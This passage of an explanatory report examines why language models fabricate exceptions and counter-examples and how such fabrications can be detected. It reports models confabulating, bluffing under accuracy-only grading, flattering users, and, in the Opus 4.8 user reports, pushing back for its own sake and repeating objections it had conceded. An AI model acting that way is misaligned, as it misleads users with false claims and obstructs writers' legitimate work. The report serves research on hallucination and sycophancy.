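Zhang and colleagues argue that snowballed claims do not come from a gap in knowledge, because the model can give the correct information in a separate session. GPT-4 could state that Hale went to Bowdoin College, so in their view it added the claim that he attended Pennsylvania's law school to stay consistent with its "yes".

A different explanation is that checking a claim is easier than finding an example, as Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest. The question in the second session named Hale, whereas the original question required GPT-4 to search through senators. Its success in the second session therefore does not show that it could have answered the original question.

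This explains the "yes" well, and Zhang and colleagues also attribute the wrong first word to a task too hard to do in one step. It explains the law school less convincingly. GPT-4 had already named Hale and given his real college, so it no longer had to search for anything, yet it added a second institution, the one in the question. Pressure from the earlier "yes" explains this addition better, although a direct association between the words in the question and the reply could have the same effect.

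Some of the false claims may also come from a gap in knowledge. GPT-4 repeated its false claim about 112 of 435 senators in the second session, including the one linking Willis Smith to Dartmouth College. The experiments may also overstate how well the model recognized false claims, because the correct answer was always "no". A model inclined to say "no" to such questions would appear to know more than it did. Asking about true claims as well, such as whether Hale attended Bowdoin, would have tested this.

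The perfect score with step-by-step prompting is also ambiguous, because "no" was always right. GPT-4 may have recalled the senators' colleges correctly and found no match, or it may have answered "no" because its search failed.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could begin the reply to the same question with "Yes" in some runs and "No" in others, then count how often the model adds a false college. They could also begin the reply with "Yes, John P. Hale" and compare the continuation with the model's answer to a plain question about where Hale studied. If the false college appears only after "Yes", the model has learned where Hale studied and the opening causes the error.

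### Reasoning models and early mistakes

Current reasoning models work through a question before they answer, as if the user had added the step-by-step instruction. No one appears to have published a repeat of the senator test on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. Related studies suggest that the early mistake can occur in the model's reasoning instead of in the first word of its answer.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models with long reasoning on interactive visual puzzles. Failures typically began when a model formed a wrong belief in the first steps, for example by misreading the screen, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on that belief. The models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, nearly always after the puzzle had become impossible to solve. They also made up evidence for the wrong belief, especially when they reasoned for longer. Because this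 analysis looks at failures, it may understate how often models recover from a bad start, and misreading a picture is also quite different from misremembering facts about a senator.

Studies of text show similar patterns. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found models repeating the same false sentence throughout their reasoning on factual questions. Sometimes the answer did not match the reasoning. One model reasoned that Freddie Keppard founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, then answered Fred Hager. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined the models' internals and found that later steps tend to draw on earlier mistakes, which makes them harder to correct.

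Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to notice an error. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, therefore recommends counting corrections as well as new false claims. It adds that a model may acknowledge a contradiction without resolving it, much as ChatGPT did when it named the Dolphins even though it noted the final "s".

The film and code studies do not show a consistent benefit from reasoning. DeepSeek Reasoner confirmed more Hitler references than DeepSeek Chat, as the table of films shows. In the code study, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 fabricated code for 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size without reasoning. MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest rate, 23%, but it used up its output limit without giving an answer on 28 of 361 requests, including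 eight that were possible. These models differ in training as well as in reasoning, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning.

The two pressures can also build on each other over a conversation. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests this with questions about images. One question presupposes an object that is not in the picture, and if the model accepts that the object is there, later questions refer to it as "it" or "they". Models tended to stay consistent with the earlier conversation instead of going back to the image. Similarly, a user who asks for more details about a false senator could lead the model to stay consistent with its earlier answer instead of checking the facts.

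### Four ways to ask

The table compares four wordings of the same request. The second column gives a prediction based on the two pressures, and the third gives the closest measurement.

| Wording | Expected effect | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a New Hampshire senator who attended Pennsylvania." | Presupposes an exception and leaves no obvious place for a denial, so it should produce the most false names | Dutta and colleagues' models confirmed far more film scenes than exist, but the researchers did not ask a neutral version of the question |
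| "Is there a New Hampshire senator who attended Pennsylvania?" | Allows "no", but invites an answer before any search | GPT-4 was wrong on 87% of such questions in 2023 |
| "List the state's senators, check where each one studied, then answer." | Delays the commitment and turns the inverse search into a series of forward checks | A general step-by-step prompt cut senator errors to zero in two models from 2023, but nobody asked them for a full list |
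| "Name one, or say 'none' if there is none." | Makes a denial an acceptable answer, but does not help the model find out whether it is true | Models still attempted 33–99% of *HALoGEN*'s impossible lists when allowed to decline |

Researchers have measured only one of these changes on the same questions with the same models, the switch from a direct question to step-by-step reasoning. The ranking of the other wordings is a prediction. The *HALoGEN* lists show that permission to decline is not enough, but they can't show how much it helped without a version that lacks it for comparison.

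Combining the last two wordings should work best when the class is small. For example, a model can check the last letter of all 32 NFL team names. With a class of thousands of people, the list is likely to be incomplete, and each extra check is another chance to misremember someone. The instruction should also put the list before the verdict, because a model that has already answered "yes" may use the list only to defend that answer.

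Another option is to tell the model to check the premise first, but the Reddit results suggest that many models cannot do this reliably. The instruction may also do harm, since *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general. A model that wrongly rejects a sound premise would deny an exception that exists.

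## Training that rewards guessing and disagreement

Telling a model that it may answer "none" helps only if the model tends to give that answer when it finds no match, and that tendency depends largely on training. Training could discourage the answer in two ways. Developers usually grade models by how many questions they get right, so guessing scores better than answering "I don't know". They also train models not to flatter users, which could lead a model to dispute a true generalisation and then invent an exception to support its objection. The evidence is much better for the effect of grading than for habitual disagreement.

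### Grading by accuracy

A student who doesn't know an answer, and loses nothing by being wrong, should guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are always in this position. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

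They compare two imaginary models. Model A admits when it is uncertain and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would decline to answer. Suppose both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and B guesses correctly on 4 of the other 40. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, B scores 64 and A scores 60, even though B gave 36 false answers and A gave none.

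Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces hallucinations, and they explain why so many remain. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and versions of a model, so a change that removes many false answers but loses a few correct ones appears to make the model worse.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On accuracy, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark answers only as right or wrong.

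This argument describes incentives, which developers can resist, and doesn't measure how far any developer's training has followed them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) explains that the company trains Claude to decline when it is not confident. On four tests of factual recall, Opus 4.8 gave the smallest share of wrong answers of the six Claude models compared, mainly because it abstained more. But its score for right answers minus wrong ones was about the same as that of Opus 4.7, which implies that it gave up roughly one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Grading that counts only right answers would therefore score it lower than Opus 4.7.

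### The confidence threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Answering beats abstaining only when this is greater than zero, so the model should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The table works this out for three penalties.

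| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

With c = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, the model should give a name even if it has only a 2% chance of being right. With c = 1, it should answer only if that chance is above 50%, and with c = 3, only if it is above 75%.

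A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving part credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a credit of c/(1 + c) for "I don't know" produces the same threshold, which is 0.75 for c = 3.

No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. The rule also works only if the model's confidence tracks the truth, and on the Reddit questions described earlier, confidence barely separated sound questions from those with a false presupposition. A model that is 95% sure of a false exception will still state it under all three thresholds.

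### Stating the scoring rule

Graders of human exams have long penalised wrong answers and told candidates about the penalty. A language model usually gets no such warning, so it can't adjust. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question states how the grader will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

An experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tested which way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. When the stated rule attached no penalty to errors, the model instead picked the better of its two answers, since abstaining would have been pointless.

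Each cell of the table shows the average score without the consistency check on the left and with it on the right. With no penalty, the score equals accuracy.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
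| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question didn't state the rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed most of the errors in three of the four models. For GPT-5, the share of questions answered wrongly (accuracy minus the penalised score) fell from about 44% to 14%. When the question stated the rule, the check improved the score in every case, including under the heavier penalties of 3 and 9.

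Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour even without the check. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that guesses carried no penalty. These models could adjust how readily they answered, but not by enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

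Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to rank the models, because they used default settings and didn't equalise costs. They also note that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. They trained no models, so the results show that scoring rules change which method looks best, but not how training under a different rule would change a model.

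### Credit for "there is no exception"

SimpleQA questions have answers, so it is enough to mark each response as right, wrong or abstained. When a question asks for an exception, the correct response may also be that none exists, and a grader that doesn't accept that answer will reward fabrication.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that no senator from New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, and it gives John P. Hale a 4% chance of being an exception. If the grader gives one point for a correct answer, including a correct denial, and doesn't penalize errors, the expected score is 0.90 for the denial and 0.04 for naming Hale. But if the grader treats "there is none" as a failure to answer, the denial scores zero, so naming Hale has the higher expected score.

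Adding a penalty fixes only part of this. With c = 1, naming Hale has an expected score of 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92, so the model should no longer do it. But if a denial still earns zero, it scores the same as "I don't know", and training would not teach a model to distinguish a class with no exceptions from one whose exceptions it doesn't know. With full credit, the denial would have an expected score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

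The grader must also mark wrong denials as errors, and the test needs questions that do have exceptions, unlike *HALoGEN*'s senator questions. If half the questions have a true exception, a model that always denies there is one averages 0.5 with no penalty for errors, 0 with a penalty of 1 and −1 with a penalty of 3. Always denying is therefore no better than always abstaining once the penalty for an error is as large as the reward for a right answer.

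### Guesses or false memories

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word and prefers "shameless guesses". According to the summary of his argument in *Worth Reading* (2026), training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise incorrect ones, so the model bluffs. The summary adds that a chatbot that keeps admitting ignorance is bad for business.

Some readers objected that pretraining does penalise wrong predictions, because any probability a model gives to a wrong token is taken from the right one. Alexander's description fits tests and later training stages that grade whole answers by accuracy, but not pretraining.

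A more serious reply is that the word "guess" suggests the model can tell it doesn't know. Several readers preferred "confabulation", the clinical term for when some patients with memory disorders report false memories without intending to deceive anyone or realising that the memories are false. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person accepts both equally. By analogy, even if a signal inside a model separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, the model may not be able to use it to recognise its own guesses.

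The experiment with stated rules suggests that both sides are partly right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, so some of their errors had been answers they could withhold, like a student's guesses. But they still gave so many false answers under the heavy penalties that they evidently could not tell many of those answers from knowledge, and "confabulation" describes these better. GPT-4's false claim about Hale could be either kind of error. Asking the same question with a stated penalty would help to decide, because a higher penalty should make the model withhold a guess but not a false memory.

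### Training a model not to agree

Sycophancy also seems to come from rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to the human preferences used in post-training. If people tend to choose replies that accept the user's premise, the reward function scores agreement higher, and training the model to increase its score can make it agree more, even with false premises.

One remedy is to train the model further on conversations in which it keeps its correct answer when a user challenges it. For *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), the researchers wrote dialogues about science in which a user gives misleading feedback. They paired each dialogue with reasoning that rejects the user's suggestion and restates the correct answer. Another model wrote this reasoning after the researchers gave it the correct answer.

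If the user is mistaken in every training example, "reject what the user suggests" fits the examples as well as "check what the user suggests". The examples also contain arguments for verdicts that somebody had already chosen. Those verdicts were correct, but a model might learn to disagree first and look for reasons afterwards. To disagree with a true generalisation, it would have to invent an exception. This habit would matter most when a user merely states a rule, since a user who asks for an exception is already inviting one.

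Controlled studies have found over-correction of this general kind. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model answered a question wrongly and a simulated user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. With the paper's own reinforcement learning method, Mistral accepted 64.8%, Llama 2 72.1% and Qwen 79.6%, while still resisting false suggestions. Over-correction therefore depends on how developers train against sycophancy.

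*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) extends the comparison to current models. It measures how often a model adopts a user's wrong answer and how often it adopts a right one after making a mistake. The two rates have a correlation of 0.90 among openly released models. Reducing sycophancy with instructions or activation steering also tended to reduce the updating that the evidence justified.

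But these two studies measured stubbornness, the tendency of a model to keep an answer it has already given. The hypothesis depends on contrariness, the tendency to take the opposite side from the user, whatever the user says. Only contrariness would lead a model to look for an exception to a rule on which it had not taken a position.

*SWAY* (2026) comes closer to measuring contrariness. It tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates. Instructing the models not to be sycophantic made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user's stance, but made Llama agree more. The questions were mostly matters of opinion, where nobody can check for an invented fact, and the disagreement came from an instruction in the prompt, not from training.

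### User reports about Claude Opus 4.8

The idea that a model might disagree first and find reasons later comes largely from users. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gathered dozens of early reactions in *Claude Opus 4.8*. One user, Ben Herzog, coined the phrase "negative sycophancy" for what he described as pushback for its own sake, with the details to come later. When he conceded that his original idea was flawed, the model disagreed again and said the idea had merit. Kamil Tylus also felt that the model had decided to push back before it had an objection, but he had noticed the same thing in Opus 4.7.

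Writers complained about Opus 4.8's editing. The programmer Steve Yegge found that it made a blog post better informed but worse, because it kept objecting to anything bold or funny. Patrick McKenzie argued with it at length about an article's thesis. It insisted that he hadn't proved certain bad acts, although the draft included an executive's written admission of them. It conceded that he was right on the facts, then raised much the same objection again within seconds. Peter Samodelkin reported that it misread what he wrote and then argued at length against the misreading.

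Other users had the opposite experience. Theo, who runs the site t3.gg, replied to Yegge that Opus 4.8 was the first Anthropic model he had enjoyed since version 4.5 and was easier to steer. A user called ASM found it willing to change its mind when given a good argument. "rain" thought it was much like Opus 4.7 but slightly less on edge. The model still flattered Jarad Johnson, telling him that his four-year-old showed signs of being a great chief executive because the boy had stayed calm after being sick on a car journey.

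Daniel Johnston's account bears most directly on counter-examples. For several months he had asked the latest Opus model to review two whole codebases every day. With Opus 4.8, both reviews came back clean for the first time, with no invented errors. Asking a model to find faults in code is much like asking it for exceptions to the claim that the code works, so a model that always looked for something to dispute would be expected to invent a fault. Like the complaints, his account is anecdotal.

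Other explanations don't involve training against sycophancy. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, suspects that efforts to make the model confabulate less left it more defensive and harder to persuade. If she is right, the same training could make a model more argumentative and less likely to invent an exception. Brian Lui saw the pushback only in incognito mode, where the model had no memory of earlier chats. With memory on, it had access to cases where he had ignored its advice and done better. Mowshowitz, who had not run into the problem, guessed that memory was the reason for him too.

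User reports do not show what training caused. They come from self-selected users who had different settings and instructions and could not see how Anthropic had trained the model. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* that every adjustment to a model generalises, so fixing one problem often creates another. That is plausible, but it would be equally true of a change made for some other reason. The complaints about disagreement also do not describe an invented person or event. The closest case is the *Seinfeld* question discussed earlier, on which Opus 4.8 often replaced a user's true statement with a false one, but nobody traced that error to training.

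### Anthropic's own measurements

Before the release, people who tried early versions of Opus 4.8 made similar complaints to Anthropic. They reported overconfidence and "excessive argumentativeness on factual claims", but also mild sycophancy. Anthropic notes that none of this was entirely new and that some of it did not match the trends in its measurements.

The main measurement was an automated audit in which other models played users and investigators in about 2,600 sessions for each model tested, and a judge model scored the results. Opus 4.8 did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on most of the honesty measures. The audit defined sycophancy as giving unprompted excessive praise or validating bad ideas, so a model could score well on that measure by never praising anything.

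Another test, particularly relevant to exceptions, followed a direct question about each false premise, such as "Does X exist?", with an indirect one, such as "How is X usually applied?" A model earned credit only if it rejected the premise both times. Opus 4.8 got the highest score, ahead of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that Opus 4.8 is less likely than earlier models to supply details of something that does not exist merely because a question assumes it does. When users proposed wrong answers to science and mathematics problems, Opus 4.8 reached the right answer more often than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, though less often than Mythos Preview.

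In all these tests the user is wrong, so disagreeing is correct. A model that rejected every premise, true or false, would do very well on the false-premise test. The results are good evidence that Opus 4.8 resists false claims, but they don't show whether it also resists true ones, which is what the users complained about.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 did report a side effect of this kind. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, the new model was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. This fits the idea that training against flattery can overshoot. But a discouraging reply is not necessarily false, and the new model also hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6.

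To test properly whether training against sycophancy makes a model invent exceptions to true generalisations, a developer would train two copies of the same model, one with examples of resisting users and one without. The developer would then give each copy a true generalisation from one user, its negation from another, and a neutral question about it from a third. A sycophantic model would tend to agree with both the generalisation and its negation, while a contrary one would dispute both. If the training does have this effect, the copy trained to resist users should invent more exceptions when a user asserts the generalisation than when a user asks about it neutrally, and this difference should be smaller in the other copy.

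## Detecting a fabricated counter-example

A user can usually check a proposed counter-example without knowing why the model produced it. Checking is easier than searching for a counter-example because the user already has a name to look up. But checking is less reliable than it looks when the same model proposes the counter-example and checks it, since a model can repeat a false claim every time it is asked.

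### Checking the senator

For GPT-4's claim that John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania, a check could go as follows:

1. State the generalisation precisely. "A senator from New Hampshire" might mean someone who represented the state or someone born there, and "attended" might or might not include an honorary degree. A clearer version is "Nobody who represented New Hampshire in the US Senate ever enrolled as a student at the University of Pennsylvania."
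2. Split the proposed exception into claims. Hale existed, he represented New Hampshire in the Senate, and he enrolled at Pennsylvania.
3. Ask about each claim in a new conversation, with a question that doesn't contain the disputed answer. "Where did John P. Hale study?" is better than "Did John P. Hale attend Pennsylvania?"
4. Compare the answers with a source outside the model, such as an official biography or the university's own records.

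The claim about Pennsylvania needs the most attention. Hale's existence and Senate seat are easy to confirm, and confirming them can make the whole answer look sound.

Step 3 is useful for rejecting an exception but not for accepting one. It exposed GPT-4's error about Hale, but GPT-4 repeated its false claim about Willis Smith and Dartmouth, and only an outside source would have exposed that error.

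A full account of Hale's education that omits Pennsylvania is good evidence against the claim. Step 4 is inconclusive if the user finds only a short entry giving his party and dates, and the exception then remains unconfirmed.

Rejecting Hale also doesn't prove the generalisation. To prove it, the user would have to check every senator the state has had, which is feasible for one state but not for a class with thousands of members.

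### Separate verification questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, automated much of this procedure, though without the outside source. One model carries out all four steps:

1. It writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

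The researchers tested the method on 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Like a request for an exception, each question gives a property and asks for examples that have it. When ChatGPT listed politicians born in New York City, it included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where they were born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston. Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, had the same problem. Only about 17% of the names on its lists were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names.

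In the best version, verification cut the average number of false names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of true names from 0.59 to 0.38. This raised the share of correct names to 36%, so most of the remaining names were still false. Losing a true name matters in a search for a counter-example because it may be the only real exception.

The results support using a fresh context. When the model could see its draft while answering the verification questions, 29% of the final names were correct, compared with 32–36% when it could not. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the difference to the model repeating what it had already written.

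They also found that open questions worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final names were correct after open questions and 19% after yes-or-no questions. In one example, when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, ChatGPT answered Washington, but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes.

When told to think step by step, Llama 2 70B wrote longer lists containing more than twice as many false names, and the share of correct names fell from 12% to 8%. The same instruction had eliminated GPT-4's errors on the senator questions, but the right answer to those was always "no", whereas here the model had to supply names.

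These are old models, and each birthplace question typically had about 600 correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether verification would lead a model to conclude that a list should be empty. The method also has a limit that applies to newer models too. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the answers come from the model's own knowledge, so without outside data the method may confirm something false.

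### Agreement between answers

A model that is guessing may guess differently next time. SelfCheckGPT, another method from 2023, uses this by drawing several answers from a model to detect hallucinations. Semantic entropy, from the same year, makes the comparison by meaning instead of by wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Hale" and "It was John P. Hale" count as one answer.
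3. Calculate how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, give the formula

SE ≈ −(1/C) × Σ log p(cᵢ | x)

where C is the number of groups and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability of group i given the prompt x. If every answer names Hale, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the score is 0. If the answers divide equally between Hale and four alternatives, each group has a probability of 0.2, and the score is about 1.6. A high score suggests a guess.

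But a low score shows only that the model's answers are consistent. If the model names Hale every time, the score is 0, just as it would be for a fact the model always gets right.

Simhi and colleagues measured how often models are consistently wrong in this way. They used small models from 2024, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a fact as known if a model answered a trivia question correctly six times out of six. When they asked the same questions with different instructions, such as a request to be accurate, the models got 3–14% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

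The researchers then looked for errors that the models made with high certainty. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and for each measure set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9–43% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold, so a method that rejects uncertain answers would miss them.

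The confident errors were also more likely to recur when the prompt changed. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under two prompts, dividing the number that occurred under both by the number that occurred under either. On one set of questions, when confidence was measured by semantic entropy, this overlap averaged 13–27%, depending on the model, compared with 4–10% for random samples of errors of the same size. When confidence was measured by token probability, the overlap was 26–41% for confident errors and 5–14% for the random samples. Most confident errors still did not recur between any two prompts, so rewording a question remains worthwhile, but it misses the ones that do recur.

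This explains why certainty-based methods scored better on average than on confident errors. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its answer did worst on these errors. Classifiers trained on the model's internal state did better, and adding more confident errors to their training data improved them by a further 1–5%.

The 9–43% is a share of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer. It excludes cases where a model never learned the fact but is confident anyway. Nobody has measured the corresponding share for false exceptions.

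### How recurring errors defeat repeated checks

The difference between errors that vary and errors that recur becomes large when a model searches a whole class. In the earlier illustration, a model checked 2,000 people for a property that none of them had and came up with 20 false exceptions. Suppose that the user now checks each of the 20, and that the check wrongly confirms 5% of false claims. If its errors are independent of those that produced the list, the expected number of false exceptions left is

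20 × 0.05 = 1

But suppose that half of the original errors recur in every check. The check then confirms all 10 of those and 5% of the other 10:

10 + 10 × 0.05 = 10.5

More generally, if N is the number of false exceptions at the start, r is the share that always recur, f is the rate at which a check wrongly confirms the rest, and k is the number of checks, then

expected number left = N × [r + (1 − r) × fᵏ]

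This assumes that the checks are independent of each other for the errors that do not recur.

| Share of errors that always recur | Left after one check | Left after two checks | Left after three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| A quarter | 5.75 | 5.04 | 5.002 |
| Half | 10.50 | 10.03 | 10.001 |

A second check removes nearly every false exception that survived the first if errors are independent. If half of the errors recur, the second check removes less than one more false exception, and further checks can never bring the total below 10.

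The evidence from GPT-4 lies between these cases. When asked again, it repeated about 26% of its false claims about senators. At that rate, one check would miss about 5 of the 20 false exceptions.

A model may also do worse on these checks than on ordinary questions, because the search picked out people the model was wrong about, and the model checks its answers using the same memory. Removing the recurring errors requires a check against a different source.

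### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates, places and citations while a model is still writing. To get training examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark which of these details in other models' answers had support. For each token, the probe then calculates

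pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the hidden state at token i, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score of any token in it, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

The table compares semantic entropy with two kinds of probe on text generated by Llama 3.3 70B. The simple probe leaves the model unchanged, and the other also trains small additions to the model. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of false details the method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

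| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with additions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

The probes did better than semantic entropy on all three tests, particularly on long answers. But long answers contain many true details, so even a 10% false-alarm rate is a problem. If an answer contains 18 true details and 2 false ones, a probe that catches 70% of the false ones would flag an average of 1.4 false details and 1.8 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

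Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop a model when it seemed about to give a false answer. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model when the probe flagged a token made its remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

Hale is a difficult case for this method because Hale and the University of Pennsylvania both exist. Obeso and colleagues note that many factual errors assert a false relation between two real things, which leaves no single false entity to flag. When the labelling model could not attribute an error to one name, it sometimes marked a longer phrase, so a probe might still respond to the words about law school. However, none of the tests included requests for exceptions.

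Most users of commercial assistants cannot see the model's hidden states, but a probe can run on an open model while it reads another model's text. Among five open models, probing a different model from the one that wrote the text typically changed the AUROC by only 0.02–0.04. Probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model reading it lacked the relevant knowledge.

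### Checking against outside sources

Looking up documents (retrieval) can correct an error that the model repeats every time. Established checkers such as SAFE and FActScore split an answer into small claims, search for evidence about each one, and check whether the evidence supports it. Obeso and colleagues consider this too slow for checking text as a model writes it, since one sentence may contain tens of claims and each claim may need several searches. A single proposed exception has only about three claims, so the delay matters much less.

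A search-based checker still makes errors. Obeso and colleagues tested the one that labelled their training data by planting false facts in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The checker caught 729 of 904 (81%) but also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed. At these rates, it would miss about 4 of the 20 false exceptions and have a 16% chance of wrongly flagging a true one. The rates for senators could be quite different, because the planted errors contradicted a well-documented page.

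In the checker's training labels, "insufficient information" counted as a sign of hallucination. This would give the right verdict on Hale if no source connected him with Pennsylvania, but the wrong one on a senator who did spend a term there if the only record of it is in an archive. People looking for an unusual exception are often looking for a poorly documented fact like this, so it is better to keep "contradicted" and "not found" as separate verdicts.

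Search has its clearest advantage on facts the model is least able to recall. In the biography tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues, Perplexity, an assistant that used search, scored 61.6 overall on a measure of factual precision, while Llama 65B with verification questions scored 71.4. However, Perplexity did better on very rare facts.

The best outside source is a complete record of the class. A user with a table of every New Hampshire senator and where each one studied can check both Hale and the generalisation itself. The conclusion is only as reliable as the table, which may omit a college that a senator left without a degree.

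### A second model as judge

Another model can also check the counter-example if it does not share the first model's errors. Simhi and colleagues found that models often made different mistakes even on facts that both had learned, which favours a judge from another model family. But they calculated the overlap between models differently from the overlap between prompts, so their figures don't show how much safer it is to switch models than to give the same model a new prompt.

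In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus tested judges on his own biography. He asked roughly 30 models to write it and marked the errors himself. Thirteen models made none, while Grok 4 made at least nine. Some of the errors resembled the claim about Hale. For instance, DeepSeek V3.1 credited Monperrus with RepairThemAll, a real program that his former students had written without him.

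He then gave each biography to five models, along with a list of false statements he had already found, and asked which of those statements the biography contained. The table gives the models' precision (the share of flagged statements that were real errors), recall (the share of errors they found) and F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
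|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.93, but its task was to match text against a list of known falsehoods. Monperrus points out that this approach cannot detect a new hallucination. Gemini had made four errors when it wrote his biography, so its score does not show how well it would judge a biography from memory.

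Such a list could help a developer test whether a new version of a model still claims that Hale attended Pennsylvania, but it would not help a user who has just received an unchecked name. That user should give the second model an outside source, or at least ask it an open question about the person without revealing the first model's answer.

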